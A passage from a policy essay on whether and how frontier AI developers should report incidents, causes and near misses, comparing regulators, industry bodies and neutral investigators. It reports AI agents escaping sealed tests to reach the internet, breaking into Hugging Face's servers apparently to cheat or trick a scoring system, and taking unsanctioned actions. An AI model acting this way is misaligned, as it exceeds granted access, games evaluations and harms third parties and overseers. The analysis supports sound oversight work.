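Trade secrets make some causes harder to report than others. A company can explain that an agent escaped through a misconfigured software store without revealing how it trains models. But if a reward taught the model to look for workarounds, the explanation may reveal part of the training recipe. Other developers probably need these lessons about training most, since any of them could make the same mistake.

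An independent reviewer can at least test a company's claim that something is secret. METR (2026) read redacted passages of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models and judged the redactions against four criteria. A reviewer of incident reports could similarly let a company remove the exact training method but insist that it state the general mistake, such as "we rewarded the agent for finishing tasks it had no permission to finish".

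Competition law restricts some of what rivals can tell one another. American and EU law prohibit agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and exchanging price or product plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Telling a competitor that agents can escape through a software store should raise little concern, but agreeing with that competitor to delay both companies' next models until they fix the problem is much riskier, even if the delay would be good for safety. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Forum built its system with antitrust compliance in mind, but similar guidance for AI incidents would still give cautious lawyers less reason to block a useful warning.

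A compulsory report raises fewer problems of this kind because competitors do not have to agree on anything. A law requires the company to send the report, and the authority decides what the company's rivals learn.

Removing names would not protect the companies much. More than 220 operators contribute to the airlines' pooled data, while a member of the Forum reading about another member's failure has only five companies to consider. Suppose the notice mentions a browser agent, and only three of the five sell one. If it adds that the agent was filling in forms for a test, and one of those three has just cut off internet access in its tests, the reader can identify the company. An editor could remove those details too, but the result might be as uninformative as the EU's summaries of bank failures. It would be better to assume that rivals will identify the company, and to limit what they,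 regulators and plaintiffs may do with the report.

The Forum also warns that companies would share less if sharing triggered a duty to report to the government. That concern is reasonable for minor problems. But if the law already requires a company to report an incident, telling its rivals shouldn't excuse it from telling the regulator. A law could provide that sharing neither creates nor removes a duty to report.

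### Whether rivals would report each other

Developers have a motive to expose each other's failures, the expertise to do it, and sometimes the evidence. If OpenAI's agents had attacked one of Google's servers instead of Hugging Face's, Google would have had the logs. Engineers who change jobs know about incidents at their previous employer, though confidentiality agreements may discourage them from disclosing them.

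But every developer has incidents of its own, so a company that reports a rival may expect the rival to do the same, and all of them may find it safer to stay quiet. With so few companies, this silence could develop without anyone proposing it. Requiring companies to report any attack on their own systems, whoever was behind it, would make retaliation harder to justify.

A company's report about a rival would be trustworthy to the extent that others could check it. Server logs showing requests from the rival's address are good evidence, especially if the rival's own logs match. A claim that the rival's training produces deceptive models is much weaker, because the accuser cannot see the training and gains if customers believe the claim. An authority should treat reports about rivals as leads, much as NHTSA does with crash reports, and penalise deliberate falsehoods.

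Tests of released models fall in between. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* indicates that they later came close to a further agreement. Others can repeat a test of a public model, so neither company has to trust the other's account of the result. But these tests would not have given warning of the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it.

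### Who should hold the reports

| | Regulator | Industry body | Neutral third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing example** | NHTSA, for driverless cars | INPO, for nuclear plants; the Frontier Model Forum | NASA and MITRE, for aviation; METR |
| **Power to compel reports** | Yes, if the law provides it | Only over members | None of its own |
| **Why a company might hold back** | Penalties, lawsuits, public records | Rivals run the organisation | Staff may take secrets to a rival |
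| **What might bias the holder** | Political pressure; dependence on the company's information | A wish to make the industry look safe | A need for continued access and money |

An industry body would probably understand the reports best, but the Forum is a poor choice to hold all of them. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the Forum's six members. The Forum also has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer, whose pressure makes it expensive to ignore INPO. A regulator can reach every developer, but engineers may write less candidly for an agency that can fine their employer.

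A neutral organisation has already handled confidential data from several competing developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. An analyst who sees four companies' records can notice when three of them have made the same mistake, a pattern that no company could have found alone. According to The Indian Express, safeguards under discussion for embedded evaluators include barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make such comparisons harder, but a central team could still compare what separate embedded teams report.

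It would probably be best to split the job between the regulator and a neutral organisation. The regulator would require the reports, set the penalties and guarantee access by law, while the neutral organisation would store the detailed accounts, analyse them and write the lessons. Aviation works roughly like this. Pilots send their reports to NASA, but the FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere. The neutral organisation would need public or pooled funding, and a duty to tell the regulator at once about an imminent danger or a deliberately false report.

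The neutral organisation would also need excellent security, because its records of unrepaired weaknesses at every leading AI developer would be extremely valuable to a hostile government. In January 2024 hackers got into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, although CISA found no evidence that they took any data. The neutral organisation should therefore leave the most dangerous technical details on the developers' premises and inspect them there.

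## Whether frontier AI developers should have to report causes and share lessons

Before choosing who should hold the reports, a legislature has to decide whether to require them at all. The case for making frontier AI developers report the causes of their failures, and for passing the lessons to other developers, has four premises:

1. Similar failures happen at more than one company.
2. Companies know about failures that nobody else knows about.
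3. They will not share enough of what they know unless they have to.
4. Developers that learn the cause of someone else's failure fix the same weakness in their own systems.

If all four are true, a duty to report would prevent some failures that voluntary disclosure would not. It would be worth having if the damage prevented exceeded the cost of the reports.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that failures recur across developers is suggestive but recent. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares incidents from tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. In each group, agents pursuing a goal found the permitted route blocked and looked for another. The institute's tests are the most useful comparison because they included models from both companies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol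 took two in 35.

But similar behaviour can have different causes. Anthropic's agents got online because of a misconfiguration in exercises that a partner had built, while OpenAI's exploited a flaw in an internal software store. Fixing that flaw would not have helped Anthropic. Both companies could have used the more general lesson that developers should check that a test environment is sealed before the test starts. Weaknesses in the models themselves may carry over more directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that people can reuse a jailbreak for one language model on many others.

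The best-supported premise is that companies know about failures that outsiders don't. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of the 2026 incidents only by rereading their own transcripts, and OpenAI has been notifying dozens of outside organisations as it works through its logs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six steps between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half the remaining incidents were lost at each step, only one in 64 would reach the database. Outsiders sometimes find failures first. Transluce, an independent laboratory, traced AI agents' probing of public websites back to March 2026. The earliest activity known before that was in May.

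Whether companies would share enough voluntarily is harder to judge. NASA's scheme for pilots has received more than two million reports. A similar NASA scheme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those withdrew, according to Wei and Heim. They think AI developers may be equally hard to persuade, because these companies compete with one another and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models.

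OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the 2026 incidents without a clear legal duty to, although Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI came forward. Every real incident in Lemieux and Abouzeid's dataset that a developer disclosed happened at one of these two companies. When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders cannot tell whether other developers had fewer incidents or did not disclose them.

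There is little evidence that sharing the causes of incidents leads to fixes. A developer can act on its own findings. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised. But it is hard to find public examples of a developer changing its systems because a competitor explained a failure, and hospitals mostly respond with training and reminders, even to their own analyses. Incident reports help by limiting further harm and prompting corrective actions. They do not prevent the original hazard, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out.

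A duty to report causes would achieve little unless other developers had to respond. When the NRC sends a bulletin about a fault, nuclear plants usually have to answer in writing. AI developers could likewise be required to say whether they had the same weakness and what they did about it. After a few years, their answers would show whether sharing causes leads to fixes.

### Who wants what

Nearly everyone in this debate wants some form of reporting. They disagree mainly about whether developers should have to report near misses and who should determine the causes of incidents.

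CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wants three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could volunteer reports of others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report what they had noticed. CSET wants all three because each misses something when used alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reports missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

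An independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. A follow-up paper by CSET sets out what a compulsory report should contain, including the harm, technical data and the circumstances, and leaves the agency to uncover what is not yet apparent at the time of the report. This division of labour is realistic, since a developer may take months to understand an incident, but it depends on an agency that the United States does not have.

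*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the most demanding proposal. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training find and exploit a software flaw. If an untrained user does so with the model's help, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if nobody is harmed.

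The agency could then test the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings, and require all relevant developers to make the changes that its root-cause analysis supports. This would directly address the weak link between causes and fixes. The definition of an incident also adapts to each model, so legislators do not have to predict every kind of failure.

But a developer that makes fewer or vaguer claims would have fewer incidents to report, so the agency would have to review the claims before release. Ortega's paper also covers only models already available to the public, though it notes that developers could write similar cases for internal ones. The regime as written would not have covered most of the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased research model carried it out.

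Wei and Heim, of the think tank RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), are less prescriptive. They think compulsory reports may suit severe incidents, with a quick notice that the developer can add to later. They also recommend that governments and industry consider voluntary or compulsory channels for reporting near misses, mainly because serious accidents are too rare to provide enough lessons by themselves. They note a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses.

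The Frontier Model Forum also wants near misses to go through voluntary channels, but it is more worried about mandatory reporting. In its May 2026 issue brief, it warns that broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings and bury serious reports among trivial ones. It wants legal definitions with concrete thresholds, written with help from the companies that must report. Its members stand to gain from a narrow law, but Bommasani and colleagues, who are mostly academics, also recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later.

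In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue for wide triggers for brief reports, with narrow triggers saved for more burdensome disclosures. They point out that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, so if a law requires reports only under those conditions, the developer must investigate before it knows whether it has to report. Wide triggers seem right for the initial notification, but it is less clear that every event reported this way deserves a full root-cause analysis, which takes engineers away from other safety work.

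### When nobody knows the cause

Developers can meet a duty to state causes only if they can find those causes. Ortega concedes that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, cannot reliably explain its outputs. Lemieux and Abouzeid sorted their incidents into 16 entries and rated how confident they were about who acted and why. They were highly confident that an AI agent had acted in 13 of them, but highly confident about the reason in only one, which came from academic experiments on pricing.

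Anthropic's explanation of its earlier break-ins changed within six weeks. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault lay mainly in the test set-up. It took this view partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

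There are also three accounts of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR found that they most often joined in out of curiosity about the scoring system, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the correct answer but believed the scoring system also checked their method.

All three accounts are compatible with the same practical failures. The agents got out through a software store, and OpenAI did not respond adequately to earlier warnings. Investigators can establish such facts from logs and interviews, and other developers can check for the same faults. A report form should therefore have separate questions about how the agent was able to act and why it did so, because a developer may be able to answer only the first.

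The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. Staged reports, like the ones banks file, largely avoid this problem. They help less when the causes lie in a model's training. Those causes matter most in the long run but are the hardest to establish.

### Attackers, lawsuits and too many reports

Another worry is that explaining how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat it. But a company can report the cause to an authority and its competitors without publishing it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest making general information about risks public, especially when people have already demonstrated the same risks in other models. Details of a specific weakness would go first to those who can fix it.

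Software companies use a similar approach, but it is harder to apply to AI. Wei and Heim note that a company can often patch a security flaw, whereas unsafe behaviour by a model is probabilistic and harder to remove. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, publishing it after one company has fixed it would still expose the others. The authority may have to keep some details secret for months or years and share only the defensive measures in the meantime.

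Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that candid reports could also become evidence in court. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, replies in the same article that a good reporting system reduces the risk of losing a lawsuit, because a company that learned from others' incidents and improved its systems would have proof that it acted reasonably.

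That reply works only for companies that act on the warnings. If a developer received a report about agents escaping through a software store and left its own store open to the same escape, the report would help a plaintiff suing that developer. The law should probably allow this use of the report, since it gives developers a strong reason to act on what they read. A limited waiver like the pilots' makes more sense for the company that wrote the report.

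*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to people who need to reproduce the failure, and to courts. It cites European aviation as evidence that compulsory reports can be combined with protection from punishment.

The Forum's concern about volume is reasonable too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. Vague terms can also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed or giving regulators misleading answers. One carmaker later recalled its cars for the faults that NHTSA had identified.

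By a rough estimate, the number of near-miss reports may be manageable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, if six developers each had two harmful incidents a year, they would have up to 3,600 near misses, or about 14 per working day. A small team could sort these, especially if companies grouped events with the same cause. But AI agents perform far more tasks than nurses do, so the real number could be much higher.

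A short list of near misses that developers must report would therefore be safer than a general duty. International health rules work this way for a few diseases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments must report even a single case of smallpox. The AI list could begin with cases where an agent reaches the internet from a sealed test or disables its own monitoring. The authority could lengthen the list once it knew how many reports to expect.

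### Costs, and whether voluntary disclosure is enough

Critics of regulation often argue that compliance costs favour the largest companies, which can spread them over more revenue. Bommasani and colleagues reply that incident reports are relatively cheap, because a company has to write one only when something goes wrong. They also suggest asking for less documentation for less severe incidents.

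A developer fills in a report only after an incident, but it has to keep logs, search them and pay people to investigate alerts even in a year without one. A newcomer with one frontier model might need almost the same monitoring software as OpenAI. But training such a model is expensive, so few of these developers are small in the ordinary sense. An authority could reduce the disadvantage to smaller developers by providing shared tools and giving them longer to complete a root-cause analysis. It should not give them longer to send the first notice, since a small company's AI agent can do as much damage as a large company's.

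Mandatory reporting also costs governments money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer mandatory cyber incident reporting. Reporting for frontier AI would cost much less, because the cyber law covers companies across many industries, but an underfunded authority would still lack the staff time to read the reports it collected.

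Some evidence supports the claim that voluntary disclosure already works. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in contains much more than SB 53 would have required, and the Forum says that sharing has led to improvements at its member companies. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Requiring all developers to disclose would reduce that disadvantage.

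Compulsory reports can also show whether a problem is getting worse, which voluntary ones rarely can. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents that reached the AI Incident Database through the news with the collision reports California requires from companies that test driverless cars. The database had no driverless-car incidents for 57% of the months in the study, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. Combining the state's collision reports with mileage gave a much more reliable collision rate.

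Requiring developers to report incidents would not make the counts complete. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with mandatory reporting can be low, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. To calculate an incident rate, the authority would also need to know how much developers use their agents, measured, for example, in test runs or hours of activity.

### Three designs

The table compares three possible laws. The narrow duty resembles California's law but also requires a final report on the cause. The wider duty uses the federal agencies' definition of a control incident. In the third design, developers choose what to report, but an independent investigator can open a case and demand records.

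| | Narrow duty after serious harm | Wider confidential duty | Voluntary reports with an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers must do** | Report the cause and corrective actions after a death, serious injury or major damage | Report control incidents and listed near misses, and respond to lessons from other companies | Give the investigator records and interviews once a case opens |
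| **What it would catch from 2026** | None of the four incidents described earlier | Hugging Face; probably the Medicare portal and visa forms; possibly the Philadelphia tip | Any incident the investigator knew about and chose to examine |
| **Main costs** | A few detailed reports a year | Constant monitoring, secure storage and staff to analyse perhaps thousands of reports | Expert investigators, and engineers' time at the companies concerned |
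| **What it would miss** | Warnings before the first serious accident | Events that companies hide or fail to recognise | Failures that no outsider sees and no company volunteers |
| **Works best if** | Serious accidents start small, or companies share near misses anyway | Near misses have the same causes as disasters, and confidentiality makes companies candid | Companies explain their own failures badly, and the important failures become known |

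The Hugging Face break-in shows the difference in timing. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The wider duty would have required OpenAI to report this first event as a control incident. An outside analyst could then have asked how OpenAI had closed the route, and other developers could have checked their own test environments. But the managers responsible did not understand the early signals, so the company might not have recognised that it had to report the event.

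Under the narrow duty, OpenAI would not have had to report anything even after the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. An investigator could have opened a case on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack. That was too late to prevent the attack, but the investigator could have examined the warnings in May and June, which the outside review did not cover. An investigator could not have helped with the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI told someone about it.

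Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, using ten incidents and variations of them. Because the criteria concern international responses, the results apply only loosely to national law. Even so, the near-miss criterion covered an incident that a rule limited to serious harm would have excluded, the exposure of a database on a platform for AI agents, which had done little damage but could have done a great deal.

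They also found that all three designs miss harms with no clear beginning, such as psychological damage that builds up over many conversations with a chatbot, because no single conversation would meet the trigger. Gomez and colleagues propose a method from banking, in which a company tracks the normal rate of a problem and raises an alarm when the rate changes abnormally. This would have to be a separate duty, because there is no single event for a root-cause report to explain.

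The best design depends heavily on how bad the first serious accident is likely to be. Suppose the wider duty costs developers and the government $50 million a year more than the narrow one. It would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by five percentage points, or of a $100 billion accident by 0.05 percentage points. These costs are invented, but the comparison shows why people who expect only modest accidents tend to prefer a narrow duty, while those who think AI could cause a catastrophe want reports of near misses.

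The case for an investigator depends less on the size of the accident than on how far developers can be trusted to explain their own failures. A legislature could add an investigator to either duty, much as CSET proposes. Adding one to the wider duty would be the most expensive option, but the investigator could then choose cases from the confidential reports instead of waiting for a victim to go public, and could rerun the failures whose stated causes looked doubtful.
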